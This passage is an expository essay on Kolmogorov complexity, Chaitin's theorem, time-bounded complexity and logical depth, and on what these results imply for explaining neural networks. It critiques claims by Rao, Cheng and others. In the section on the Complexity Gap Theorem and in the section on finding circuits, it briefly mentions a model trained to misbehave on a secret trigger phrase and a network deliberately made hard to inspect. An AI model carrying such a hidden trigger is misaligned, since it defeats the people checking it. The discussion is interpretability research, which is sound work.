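3. S always finds such a string. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so only finitely many strings have complexity n or less, and the list of strings never ends.
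4. The text of S is the same for every n, apart from n itself. Say the fixed part, including C, takes k bits. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, so S has about k + log₂ n bits.
5. S prints a string that no program of n bits or fewer can print. But once n is large enough, k + log₂ n is smaller than n, so S is itself such a program. This is a contradiction, and C cannot exist.

For example, suppose the fixed part of S takes 100,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write in binary. S would then be a 100,020-bit program that prints a string whose shortest program is longer than 1,000,000 bits.

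### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

Chaitin showed in the 1970s that it is also impossible to prove that a particular object has no short description, except for small values of complexity, even with an argument tailored to that object. His theorem applies to any formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a program to check proofs, such as Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small trusted component, the kernel, which must check every proof before it counts as valid.

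The theorem is that every consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic has a constant L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any particular string x. The proof is similar to the previous one. For any number n, a program can generate every possible proof in order of length, check each one, stop at the first that proves "K(x) > n" for some particular x, and print that x. The proof checker and loop take a fixed number of bits, k, and specifying n takes about log₂ n more. If n is much bigger than k, the whole program has fewer than n bits, so any x it prints has K(x) less than n. Running the program is a finite calculation that the system can reproduce, so the system would prove that K(x) is at most n as well as greater than n. A consistent system therefore cannot prove "K(x) > n" for any x when n is that large.

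The constant L is roughly the size of a proof checker. If a checker for Lean and the surrounding loop fit into a million bits, then Lean cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity much above a million. By the counting argument, though, almost every string of two million bits has a complexity of nearly two million. Somebody who flips a coin two million times can therefore be practically certain that the result has no short description, but cannot prove it in Lean. Adding axioms gives a new system whose constant is higher by at most about the length of those axioms.

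### Upper bounds

These theorems restrict lower bounds on description length, but upper bounds are easy to find. To show that K(x) is at most m, it is enough to run an m-bit program that prints x. A compressed file together with the software that unpacks it is such a program, so every compressor gives an upper bound. One can also run all programs side by side, a few steps of each in turn, and keep the shortest that has printed x so far. Its length eventually falls to K(x), but no general method can determine when it has stopped falling.

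No program can find the shortest description of every object it is given, and it is normally impossible to prove that a description is the shortest. Researchers can still find a short explanation of a network by insight, experiment or luck, and others can check it. Finding one settles whether a short description exists. Failed searches may suggest that there is none, but Chaitin's theorem rules out a proof once the length in question exceeds a constant that depends on the formal system used.

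The Riemann hypothesis is a recent example of how quickly an upper bound can fall. It states that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, apart from a known series at the negative even numbers. The positions of the zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof Alpöge released on 20 November is correct. The proof is 17 million lines long, not counting Mathlib, the shared Lean library of mathematics it builds on, so this is its length for a reader who already has the library.

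Even a general-purpose compressor shrinks the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from 61.6 gigabytes, in the bare format that checking programs read, to 7.7 gigabytes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). By the counting argument, fewer than one in 2 to the power of 430 billion files of the original size has a description that much shorter.

People and AI achieved a much larger reduction by reworking the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which is more than 200 times shorter. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, six different checking programs accepted it. Sernau's group also released a readable edition, which runs to about 300,000 lines because it is meant to be easier to use.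 Nobody knows how close 76,000 lines is to the minimum.

A narrower result shows even more clearly how misleading a known length can be. Earlier in November, a separate project had checked a very long list of cases to prove in Lean that the hypothesis holds for all zeros up to a height of 10⁸, meaning those whose imaginary part is at most a hundred million. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mastodon, quotes the project's figures of 240 million lines (66 million without documentation and blank lines) and more than 240,000 hours of processor time. The full theorem implies this result immediately because it gives a general argument that covers all zeros. Within two weeks, the shortest known Lean proof of the narrower result therefore went from tens of millions of lines to roughly 76,000.

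### Limiting the running time

K(x) puts no limit on how long the shortest program runs. A program that takes longer than the age of the universe to print x counts the same as an equally short one that takes a second, so K(x) is a poor measure of what people want from an explanation. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity fixes this by adding a time limit t(n), such as n², where n is the length of x in bits. Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps.

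Kᵗ is computable. A program can run every candidate of up to slightly more than n bits for t(n) steps each, and the time limit cuts off candidates that would never stop. But there are about 2ⁿ candidates, so this method is infeasible for strings of even a few hundred bits. Whether a fast method exists is a central question in cryptography.

Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average, for polynomial time limits t(n) that are at least slightly greater than n. "Mildly hard on average" means that, for some polynomial p(n), every efficient method, even one that uses random choices, gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. A one-way function is quick to compute but hard to reverse. Given its output for a random input, no efficient method has more than a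 negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. Much of cryptography, including shared-key encryption and digital signatures, is possible only if such functions exist.

One half of the proof builds a one-way function out of Kᵗ. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. Anyone who could reverse this function could find Kᵗ(x) by looking for an input that gives the output (1, x), then (2, x), and so on. The first ℓ that worked would be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps. A method that rarely fails on the function's outputs would also rarely fail on random strings, because the function produces each string of n bits with a probability not much lower than fair coin flips would. So if Kᵗ is hard to compute on average, the function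 must be hard to reverse.

The other half starts from a one-way function and uses it to build a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient method can tell apart from coin flips. Each output has a short description that runs quickly (the seed and the generator), whereas a string of coin flips almost never does. A fast method for computing Kᵗ would therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from coin flips.

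For example, a gigabyte of zeros encrypted with a 256-bit key has a very short description that reproduces it quickly, consisting of the key, the encryption program and an instruction to write zeros. Without the key, the file looks like noise. If good encryption is possible, some objects have short, usable descriptions that nobody can find in a reasonable time. A trained network could in principle be one of them, but Liu and Pass's theorem gives no evidence that any actual network is, because it concerns the average over all strings and a network is not a typical string.

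Later results extended the connection to other measures. Leonid Levin's measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. In 2021 Liu and Pass showed that average-case hardness of this measure is also equivalent to the existence of one-way functions, provided that the methods for computing it may give wrong answers without warning. If a method must report failure instead of answering wrongly, hardness is equivalent to a much weaker conjecture, that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast randomised method. In 2022 Rahul Ilango, Hanlin Ren and Rahul Santhanam extended the connection to K itself, proving that one-way functions exist if and only if there is some efficient way of generating random strings for which K is hard even to approximate. These equivalences leave open whether one-way functions exist.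 A proof that they do would also show that P differs from NP.

### Logical depth

A time limit excludes programs that run longer than a chosen bound. *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), by the IBM physicist Charles Bennett, instead measures how slow an object's short programs are. Bennett thought K was a poor measure of how much of value an object contains, because K is highest for sequences of coin flips, which have little value. K is low both for a row of zeros and for a table of the Moon's positions over the next thousand years. Running time distinguishes the two, because the table follows from a few laws but takes a long calculation to produce.

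In a common simplified form, the logical depth of a string x at significance level s is the shortest running time among all programs that print x and are at most s bits longer than the shortest one. The allowance of s bits keeps a string from counting as deep when a slightly longer program prints it quickly. For example, if the shortest program for a string runs for a thousand years but another program five bits longer prints it in a second, the string's depth is at most one second whenever s is at least 5.

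Bennett justified the definition in terms of probability. If a computer's program is chosen by coin flips, a particular m-bit program has probability 2⁻ᵐ, so each extra bit halves the chance. Suppose every fast program for x is at least 100 bits longer than the shortest one. Then explaining x as the product of a quick process means assuming at least 100 bits of coincidence, and a long computation is a far more plausible origin.

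By this measure, a row of zeros and a million coin flips are both shallow. The first million cells of Rule 30's centre column appear to be deep, but proving it would require ruling out every short program that is faster than the known ones. Bennett also proved a "slow growth law", which states that a fast process, even one that uses random choices, has only a small chance of turning a shallow object into a much deeper one.

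In Bennett's account, the value of a message is the work its sender has probably done and its receiver does not have to repeat. Tables of logarithms and the weights of a trained network both have this kind of value.

### A network with a very short recipe

The length of a description can be a poor guide to its usefulness, as a network that learns a game only by playing against itself shows. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from random weights and learned each game without human examples. For any position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these numbers to choose moves, and the finished games become training examples for the next version of the network. The chess version beat Stockfish, then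 one of the strongest chess programs, with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games.

The main part of the network has 19 blocks with two layers each, and each layer has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights. Including the remaining layers, the network has about 23 million weights, or around 740 million bits at the usual 32 bits per weight. A complete description of these weights needs only the rules of chess, the training code and a random seed, from which a program generates all the "random" choices in the run. Even if the code takes a megabyte, or 8 million bits, this description is about ninety times shorter than the weights.

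This holds only for training that engineers have made exactly repeatable. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play games in parallel, and small timing differences can change the order in which games reach the training program. To reproduce a past run bit for bit, the description would also have to record those differences, and the record might be long.

The weights from a repeatable run therefore have a complexity of at most about 8 million bits, and we can know this even though K is uncomputable. But the recipe doesn't explain how the network plays. The code contains no information about when to give up a bishop for a strong attack, beyond what is implicit in the rules. To learn that from the recipe, one would have to carry out the training. For chess this took nine hours on the 5,000 chips, or 45,000 chip-hours, which is about five years on a single chip. The run produced 44 million games. The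 program simulated 800 continuations before each move, so at about 100 moves per game, the training took about 3.5 trillion evaluations by the network. Repeating it would only reproduce the weights, which are already stored in a file.

The two time-sensitive measures give different results for this recipe. Nine hours on those chips amount to at most about 10²² arithmetic operations. For a string of 740 million bits, a limit of n² steps allows only about 5 × 10¹⁷, which rules out the training recipe, while a limit of n³ easily allows it. Levin's measure adds only the logarithm of the running time, which is about 73 for 10²² operations, so five years of chip time add 73 bits to a recipe of millions. A short description can therefore score well even on a measure that takes time into account and still be useless as an explanation. A reader needs a description from which particular facts about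 the network's play follow with little work.

Language models have no recipe as short as AlphaZero's, because a recipe for one must include the text on which its makers trained it.

### Searching for a proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. A program could be written to go through every possible text in order of length and stop at the first one that Lean's kernel accepts as a proof of the hypothesis. The program needs a proof checker, a formal statement of the hypothesis and a loop. It picks out a single proof, the shortest (or the first in alphabetical order, if several are equally short). Before November 2026 nobody knew whether this search would ever stop. Alpöge's proof showed that it does, and Sernau's shorter version set a limit on how far it would have to go.

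Running this search is infeasible. Even if the shortest proof were a single page of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each, there could be up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ texts to check before reaching it, whereas the observable universe has around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Levin's measure accounts for this by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Trying every text of up to m bits takes at least 2ᵐ steps, whose logarithm is m, so the search instruction scores no better than writing the proof out.

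At the other extreme, the published proof is very long but quick to check. One of the checkers that Sutherland ran, con-leche, checked all of it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Its creator, Breitner, formally proved that it never accepts a false theorem. Quick checking has not led people to understand the proof, though. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people had digested them, and put this one last.

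Writing the argument out in ordinary mathematical language did not help much. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version has about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge has admitted that the figure of more than 250,000 in his announcement was a joke. Two shorter accounts followed within two weeks. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of several AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much more compact derivation but leaves one essential arithmetic bound unproved. Readers of either account still need the Lean code for the missing steps.

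## What the theorems prove about explaining a network

A network computes a function f, whose Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f(x) for every input x. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses this measure to work out how accurate an explanation of a given length can be. Its central theorem is true but weak, and several of its stronger results are false as stated.

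### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao treats an AI system as a function f and an explanation of it as another function g, which takes the same inputs and approximates f's outputs. For any number k, the functions with K(g) ≤ k form a class that counts as interpretable at level k. The error of the best explanation at that level is

ε_f(k) = the smallest error E(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k.

E can be the worst-case error, the largest difference between f(x) and g(x) on any input, or the average error over inputs drawn from a probability distribution D. Conversely, κ_f(δ) is the length of the shortest program with an error of at most δ.

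The Complexity Gap Theorem is that if K(g) is less than K(f) − c, where the constant c depends only on the universal computer, then g and f differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) would be no greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The proof uses only the definition of K. K(f) is the length of the shortest exact description of f, so no exact description is shorter. K(f) can be far smaller than the file of weights, so if "the original model" means that file, Rao is misleading in taking the theorem to mean that an explanation much simpler than the original model must fail somewhere. A network with a million weights may have learned only to tell even numbers from odd ones, which a one-line program can also do. AlphaZero's training recipe is also far shorter than its weights, which is consistent with the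 theorem.

The theorem also guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input, though a counting argument gives a slightly stronger bound. Suppose that f answers yes or no to inputs of n bits, and that an explanation g is wrong on m of them. A program can compute f by running g and reversing its answer on a stored list of those m inputs. The list takes about m × n bits, so K(f) is at most about K(g) + mn. If f takes 1,000-bit inputs and g is a million bits shorter than K(f), then g must be wrong on at least about a thousand inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, so the error rate could still be practically zero.

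A thousand errors can matter a great deal if they occur on important inputs. If someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears, an explanation that omits the phrase may be almost perfectly accurate and still useless to a safety researcher.

Rao also derives a lower bound on the worst-case error of a shorter explanation, equal to the smallest possible change to any one output. For yes-or-no outputs, this is again one wrong answer. For outputs that can be any real number, the smallest change is zero, so the bound gives no information.

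Many useful explanations describe a property of f without approximating it. For example, if every neuron in a network's last layer outputs zero whenever its total is negative, the network never outputs a negative number. That statement is exact, covers every input and fits on one line, however large K(f) is. The Complexity Gap Theorem does not apply, because the statement does not approximate f.

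### How much a description can save by allowing errors

Most people who want an explanation would accept some errors, so claims about average error matter more. Rao's strongest claim of this kind is about random functions. A function that answers yes or no to every n-bit input is a table of 2ⁿ answers, and a random function is a table filled in by coin flips. According to the theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, every description of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. A description would then have to be almost as long as the whole table to get the error below 25 per cent.

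This theorem is false. A description can store 90 per cent of the table and answer "no" to everything else. About half of those other answers will be wrong, which is about 5 per cent of all answers. For n = 20, the table has 1,048,576 entries, and 90 per cent of it takes 943,718 bits plus a short program to look up the answers. Rao's limit is about 1,048,556 bits, less a constant, so the theorem covers this description and requires at least 262,144 errors, but the description makes only about 52,000.

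The mistake is in the last step of the proof. For any one function g, the probability that a random table agrees with it on at least three quarters of the inputs is at most e to the power −2ⁿ/8, or about 2 to the power −0.18 × 2ⁿ. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ functions with descriptions of up to k bits. Multiplying the two numbers gives an upper limit on the probability that the table agrees this closely with at least one of these functions (a union bound). When k is close to 2ⁿ, the product is far above 1, so it places no limit on the probability. For n = 20, it is about 2 to the power 859,000. Rao asserts that the product is small, but this is true only if k is below about 0.18 × 2ⁿ, or 189,000 bits in this example.

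Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the exact limit. It concerns the number of bits needed to describe something when a stated amount of error is acceptable. For a table of N coin flips and a share D of wrong answers, with D below one half, the number is

(1 − H(D)) × N, where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

This again follows from counting. About 2 to the power H(D) × N tables differ from a given table in at most a share D of their entries, so one description can serve that many tables. There are 2ᴺ tables, so covering them all takes at least 2 to the power (1 − H(D)) × N descriptions, and numbering them takes (1 − H(D)) × N bits. Shannon proved that slightly more than this is enough. If a quarter of the answers may be wrong, H(¼) is about 0.811, so the limit is about 0.19 × 2ⁿ, just above what Rao's own method supports.

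| Share of wrong answers | Fewest bits possible, n = 20 | Bits if one stores part of the table and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,049,000 | 1,049,000 |
| 1% | 964,000 | 1,028,000 |
| 5% | 748,000 | 944,000 |
| 10% | 557,000 | 839,000 |
| 25% | 198,000 | 524,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A description can take fewer bits than storing part of the table. One way is to divide the answers into groups of three and store only the majority answer of each group, which is then used for all three. A quarter of the groups have no errors because all three answers agree. Each of the other groups has one wrong answer, so a quarter of all answers are wrong. This takes one bit for every three answers, or about 350,000 bits for n = 20. Schemes with larger groups can get closer to 198,000 bits. A short program can find a nearly ideal scheme by exhaustive search, so the scheme adds little to the description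 length, although the search would take impractically long.

Under the corrected theorem, a random function has no short explanation, even one that is wrong a quarter of the time. A large language model is nothing like a random function of its whole input. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10¹⁵ prompts, and a random yes-or-no function of those prompts would take about 190 trillion bits to describe even at a 25 per cent error rate. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take only about 45 trillion bits at 16 bits each, and they describe the network's behaviour on all those prompts exactly. Rao suggests more cautiously that AI systems may resemble random functions in certain regions of their input space, which the counting argument does not rule out.

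Rao also states that, in general, κ_f(δ) is at least the rate-distortion function of f, up to a constant. For a single fixed function, this is nearly true by definition, since both quantities are the number of bits needed to describe f to within error δ. Getting numbers like those in the table from rate-distortion theory also requires a probability for each function. If training makes some functions much more likely than others, the relevant number may be far lower.

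Rao's results on smooth functions have the same gap between the hardest functions and the one a network actually computes. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. One can approximate such a function by cutting the input space into small cubes and storing one value for each. With d input numbers between 0 and 1 and an allowed error of δ, this takes on the order of (L/δ)ᵈ values. For L/δ = 10 and d = 100, that is 10¹⁰⁰ values, which Rao gives as a reason why systems with many inputs are hard to explain. But this is the number of values one crude method needs, and a particular function may have a much shorter description. Rao also claims a lower bound on the error for every L-Lipschitz function, but the function that is always zero is L-Lipschitz, and a one-line program describes it without error.

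Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error. The counting argument supports this if "unrestricted" means that developers may build any function, because almost all functions are like random tables. But it gives no reason to expect that regulators face the same conflict over the networks people actually train.

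### Inputs that never occur

Rao also states in a lemma that any explanation shorter than K(f) must have an error above zero. This is true for the worst-case error, but it fails for the average error when the distribution D leaves out some inputs.

Suppose a function f of 20 bits is 0 for every input starting with 0 and random for every input starting with 1. Writing down the random half takes about 524,000 bits, so K(f) is almost certainly about that large. If D contains only inputs starting with 0, the explanation "the answer is always 0" takes a few dozen bits and has an average error of zero.

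The proof goes wrong where it deals with this case. It replaces f with a function f′ that matches f on the inputs in D and is simple elsewhere. It then shows that f′ has a description shorter than K(f). Rao regards this as a contradiction because one could describe f as f′ plus some corrections. In the example, though, the corrections take about 524,000 bits, so there is no contradiction. The related theorem that a perfect explanation needs exactly K(f) bits depends on the lemma and fails for average error in the same way.

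This matters for language models because nearly all possible prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever type. An explanation that covers only the text people write could be much shorter than one that covers every string of tokens. But it would not cover other inputs that an attacker can choose, or those that will arise when people start using the model for new tasks.

An explanation can also cover only the neighbourhood of a single input. Rao shows that the average error of such local explanations is never more than the worst-case error of a global one of the same length, because a global explanation also serves as a local one around every input. Rao also claims that for smooth functions the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. The proof uses a program that finds the small cell containing the input and returns the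 right value for that cell, but it does not count the bits needed to store the values. A short explanation does exist if the neighbourhood is small enough for a single value to suffice. For larger neighbourhoods, the number of values can grow as fast as (Lr/δ)ᵈ.

### The argument from expert systems

Cheng argues without mathematics of this kind that a language model's valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones. Cheng equates any complete set of readable rules with an expert system, and concludes from the weakness of expert systems that no such rules can cover everything a language model does.

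The argument uses the term "expert system" in two senses. At first it means any readable set of rules that could exist, including ones that nobody has written. But the evidence that expert systems are weak comes from the rule sets that engineers wrote in the 1980s after interviewing doctors, geologists and other experts. Those rule sets were weaker than today's language models, which is evidence about what people could put into rules with that method and those resources, but not about every possible set of rules.

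If every readable set of rules counts as an expert system, then some expert systems are strong. The version of the chess program Stockfish that AlphaZero beat had no neural network. Programmers had written its rules for judging positions by hand, and anyone could read them. It was far stronger than any human player or any chess program from the 1980s.

An even more direct counterexample is a printout of a language model's weights, with instructions for the multiplications and additions. This is a set of discrete rules that describes the model on every input and is exactly as capable as the model. Cheng would presumably reply that nobody can read trillions of numbers, which is fair. But then the argument depends on how long a set of rules can be before it stops being readable, and on whether a shorter one exists, and the history of expert systems doesn't settle either question.

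Cheng gives a separate reason to think that no rules could work, however long. A story in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, describes a cook who carves an ox with perfect skill. Cheng says the best angle of the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force he has used, which depends on the angle of his wrist. Cheng argues that discrete rules cannot capture variables that continuously affect one another like this, and that a language model's parameters are coupled in the same way.

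Digital computers store every weight and intermediate value with a limited number of digits, so a running network is already a discrete system. A coupled system can also have a short description even if it is slow to predict. Three bodies in space pull on one another at every moment, and Newton's law of gravitation describes this in one line, but nobody has a general shortcut for predicting their motion. Cheng's example may therefore be better evidence about running time than about explanation.

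Cheng also considers whether AI systems could provide the explanation that people cannot. The objection to a model explaining itself is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but that theorem is about what a formal system can prove, and a program can contain and print its own complete text. The objection to a larger model explaining a smaller one is that somebody would then have to explain the larger model, but that is unnecessary if people can check the explanation against the smaller network. Lean's kernel likewise checks a proof without using any information about who or what wrote it.

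Even if every step held, the conclusion would be too strong. The argument would show that rules miss some of what a language model can do, but not that they miss everything valuable. A rule set could be incomplete and still capture much that expert systems never managed. Still, the history makes it likely that rules experts can dictate will fall far short of a language model. Cheng accepts that interpretability research is worthwhile for building local understanding and reducing the most dangerous blind spots.

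### Finding an explanation that exists

A short explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. K is uncomputable, so no method finds the shortest description of every function, but researchers would accept any good description they could find with a reasonable amount of computation. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies how much computation it takes to find the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, a common first step in explaining the network.

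A circuit is a set of neurons in a network together with the connections between them. It is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. The local version of the problem takes a network, one input and a number u, and asks whether some circuit of at most u neurons is sufficient for that input. The global version requires the circuit to match the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that both versions are NP-hard. If P and NP are different, as almost everyone believes, no method solves either problem in polynomial time for every network.

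The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about circuits. The problem is to decide, from a list of who knows whom, whether there are k people who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, an input and an output. They choose the weights so that a sufficient circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons exists exactly when there are k such people. For k = 10, the circuit has 57 neurons: ten for the people, 45 for the pairs among them, and two for input and output. Anyone who could always find the smallest circuits quickly could therefore solve the problem about acquaintances quickly, along with every other problem in NP.

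Restricting the problem to small circuits does not help much. Checking every set of 20 neurons in a network of N neurons means checking on the order of N²⁰ sets. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture similar to P ≠ NP, no method can run in time equal to a modest power of N multiplied by a factor that depends only on the circuit's size. This holds even if the weights are small or the network has few input and output neurons.

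Approximate answers are also hard to guarantee. If P ≠ NP, no fast method always finds a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and for some small enough percentage, no fast method always finds one within that percentage of the smallest size. These theorems don't rule out a fast method that always stays within some larger factor of the smallest size, such as ten times. The same limits apply to human researchers and to AI systems searching on their behalf.

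Other versions of the question are much easier. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four standards for a minimal circuit and illustrates them with a toy network. The network takes two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and its six parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂ and 0. Its output is the XOR of all six, which always equals x₂.

| Standard | Requirement | Example in the toy network |
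|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

Parts 1, 2 and 3 show why the standards differ. Removing any one of them changes the output, but removing both 2 and 3 does not, because they cancel each other.

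A quasi-minimal circuit takes very few checks to find. The method puts the parts in any order and removes the first half. If the rest still works, it removes half of what remains; if not, it puts back half of what it just removed. Repeating this leads to a circuit that works but fails if the next part in the order is removed. For a million parts this takes about 20 checks, whereas the method that Hadad and colleagues give for a locally minimal circuit may need on the order of a trillion. They credit the fast method to later work by Adolfi and others. It is fast partly because its guarantee is weak. The circuit it finds may contain nearly the whole network, as parts 1 to 5 do here.

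The amount of computation also depends on what each check involves. Comparing a circuit with the network on one input takes two forward passes. Proving that they agree on every image in a continuous range takes a special verification program. Hadad and colleagues did this for some standard vision networks.

NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and the networks in these proofs were built only to encode problems about acquaintances, so the proofs don't show that trained networks are as hard to explain. Training is a similar case. In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that even for a three-neuron network, finding weights that fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. Yet engineers now routinely train networks with trillions of weights, finding good weights though not the best possible ones. Researchers may similarly find good explanations without ever finding the smallest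 circuit.

There is no guarantee that they will, though. A network's trainer had no reason to make its circuits easy to find, and someone hiding something in a network would want them to be hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider their results preliminary and conclude that fast methods will need either extra knowledge about the networks' structure or restricted architectures. They also dispute the idea that full access to a network's weights makes it easy to understand, since the hardness results already assume such access.

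A smallest circuit is not necessarily an explanation, because it is a list of neurons and somebody still has to work out what they compute. A good explanation may also involve many neurons that all do something simple.

### What makes a description explanatory

Neither description length nor completeness is enough on its own to separate good explanations from bad ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives output y for input x, but they say it is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

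On one account, an explanation in mechanistic interpretability must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, follow the causes step by step without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out wrong. A trace of the network's computation can meet all four requirements, so they are not enough to identify a good explanation.

The requirement about causes makes this standard stricter than Rao's, under which any function with the right outputs is acceptable. One program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one, while another computes 100 × 101 / 2. Both print 5,050, but the formula is a false account of how the first program works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's own, layer by layer. Such an explanation may be no faster than running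 the network, but people could use it to reason about many inputs at once.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a list of virtues, drawn from the philosophy of science, for comparing explanations that meet the basic requirements. Part of the motivation was a case in which two research teams explained the same model with contradictory mechanisms, though both explanations seemed valid. The virtues include accuracy on the data used to build the explanation, success on new data, and the ability to connect observations that otherwise look unrelated. They also include simplicity, which is measured in three ways: the number of things the explanation refers to, its length in bits and its Kolmogorov complexity.

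They also value explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

With base-2 logarithms and complexity in bits, a special case that takes 30 bits to write is worth adding only if it makes the observed data more than 2³⁰ times as probable. A list of exceptions that each explain one odd result usually fails this test. A trace is perfectly accurate on its one input, but it is enormously long and predicts nothing about any other input.

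Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest a rough standard that the length of a useful explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. They compare the trade-off between precision and simplicity to the one in rate-distortion theory.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, reaches a similar position by asking what an algorithm is. Seiller represents an algorithm as a finite diagram of steps, each labelled with an operation. A program implements the algorithm if replacing each label with code for its operation can produce that program. Euclid's method, for example, finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by replacing them with the smaller number and the remainder of their division, and repeating until the remainder is zero. For 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. One program might find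 each remainder by repeated subtraction, and another by long division. Both implement the method with "find the remainder" as a single step, but only the first also implements the version that spells out the subtractions. The same program can therefore have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail.

One could call a network's full list of weight matrices an algorithm in this sense, but Seiller argues that it is uninformative, because an algorithm should describe the programs that implement it succinctly and intelligibly. The proposed test is whether the algorithm's size grows more slowly than the program's. If the limit were the square root of the program's size, for instance, a program of a trillion symbols would need an algorithm of at most a million. By the usual counting argument, the share of programs that pass such a test falls to zero as programs get longer. Seiller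 infers that we should not expect a network with arbitrary weights to have a succinct algorithm, and regards having one as a strong form of explainability.

The counting argument needs a fixed procedure for turning algorithms into programs, which the definition leaves out. Without one, every program implements the algorithm with a single step labelled "do everything", because one can replace that label with the whole program. This algorithm is as succinct as possible and explains nothing. Seiller mentions a fixed procedure when linking succinctness to Kolmogorov complexity. Such a procedure rules out the trivial algorithm because the label has to stand for one particular piece of code. Explanations of networks have the same problem. "This group of neurons detects sarcasm" is a short description, but someone who wants to predict when the neurons will respond still needs to know what the network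 treats as sarcasm.

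## The case that training finds irreducible computations

The argument's second premise is that capable networks perform computations with no shortcut. The limits on description length don't support this premise, because they hold for every function, whichever ones training tends to find. Wolfram's evidence for the premise comes from systems much simpler than neural networks, in which he could draw and inspect every intermediate value.

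### Rule arrays

Wolfram started from the grid that a cellular automaton fills in row by row. In an ordinary automaton, every cell follows the same rule. In what he calls a rule array, each position in the grid can use either of two rules, and these choices correspond to a network's weights. His first example uses Rule 146, which makes a cell black when the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111, and Rule 4, which does so only when they are 010.

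Training is trial and error. A program picks a position at random, switches it to the other rule and runs the array again. It keeps the switch if the result is no further from the target than before, and otherwise undoes it. Wolfram calls each switch a mutation, by analogy with evolution. His first target was a pattern that grows from one black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. The program found an array that produces such a pattern, and different random choices led to different arrays that also worked.

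A person can easily meet this target. Under Rule 4 a lone black cell stays where it is forever, and under Rule 146 its position turns white. So it is enough to use Rule 4 everywhere except in the black cell's column at the step when the cell should die, and to use Rule 146 there. Wolfram points out that this kind of solution exists but that random mutation normally misses it. Some of the arrays he found were fairly simple, but in most of them an intricate pattern just happened to last 50 steps.

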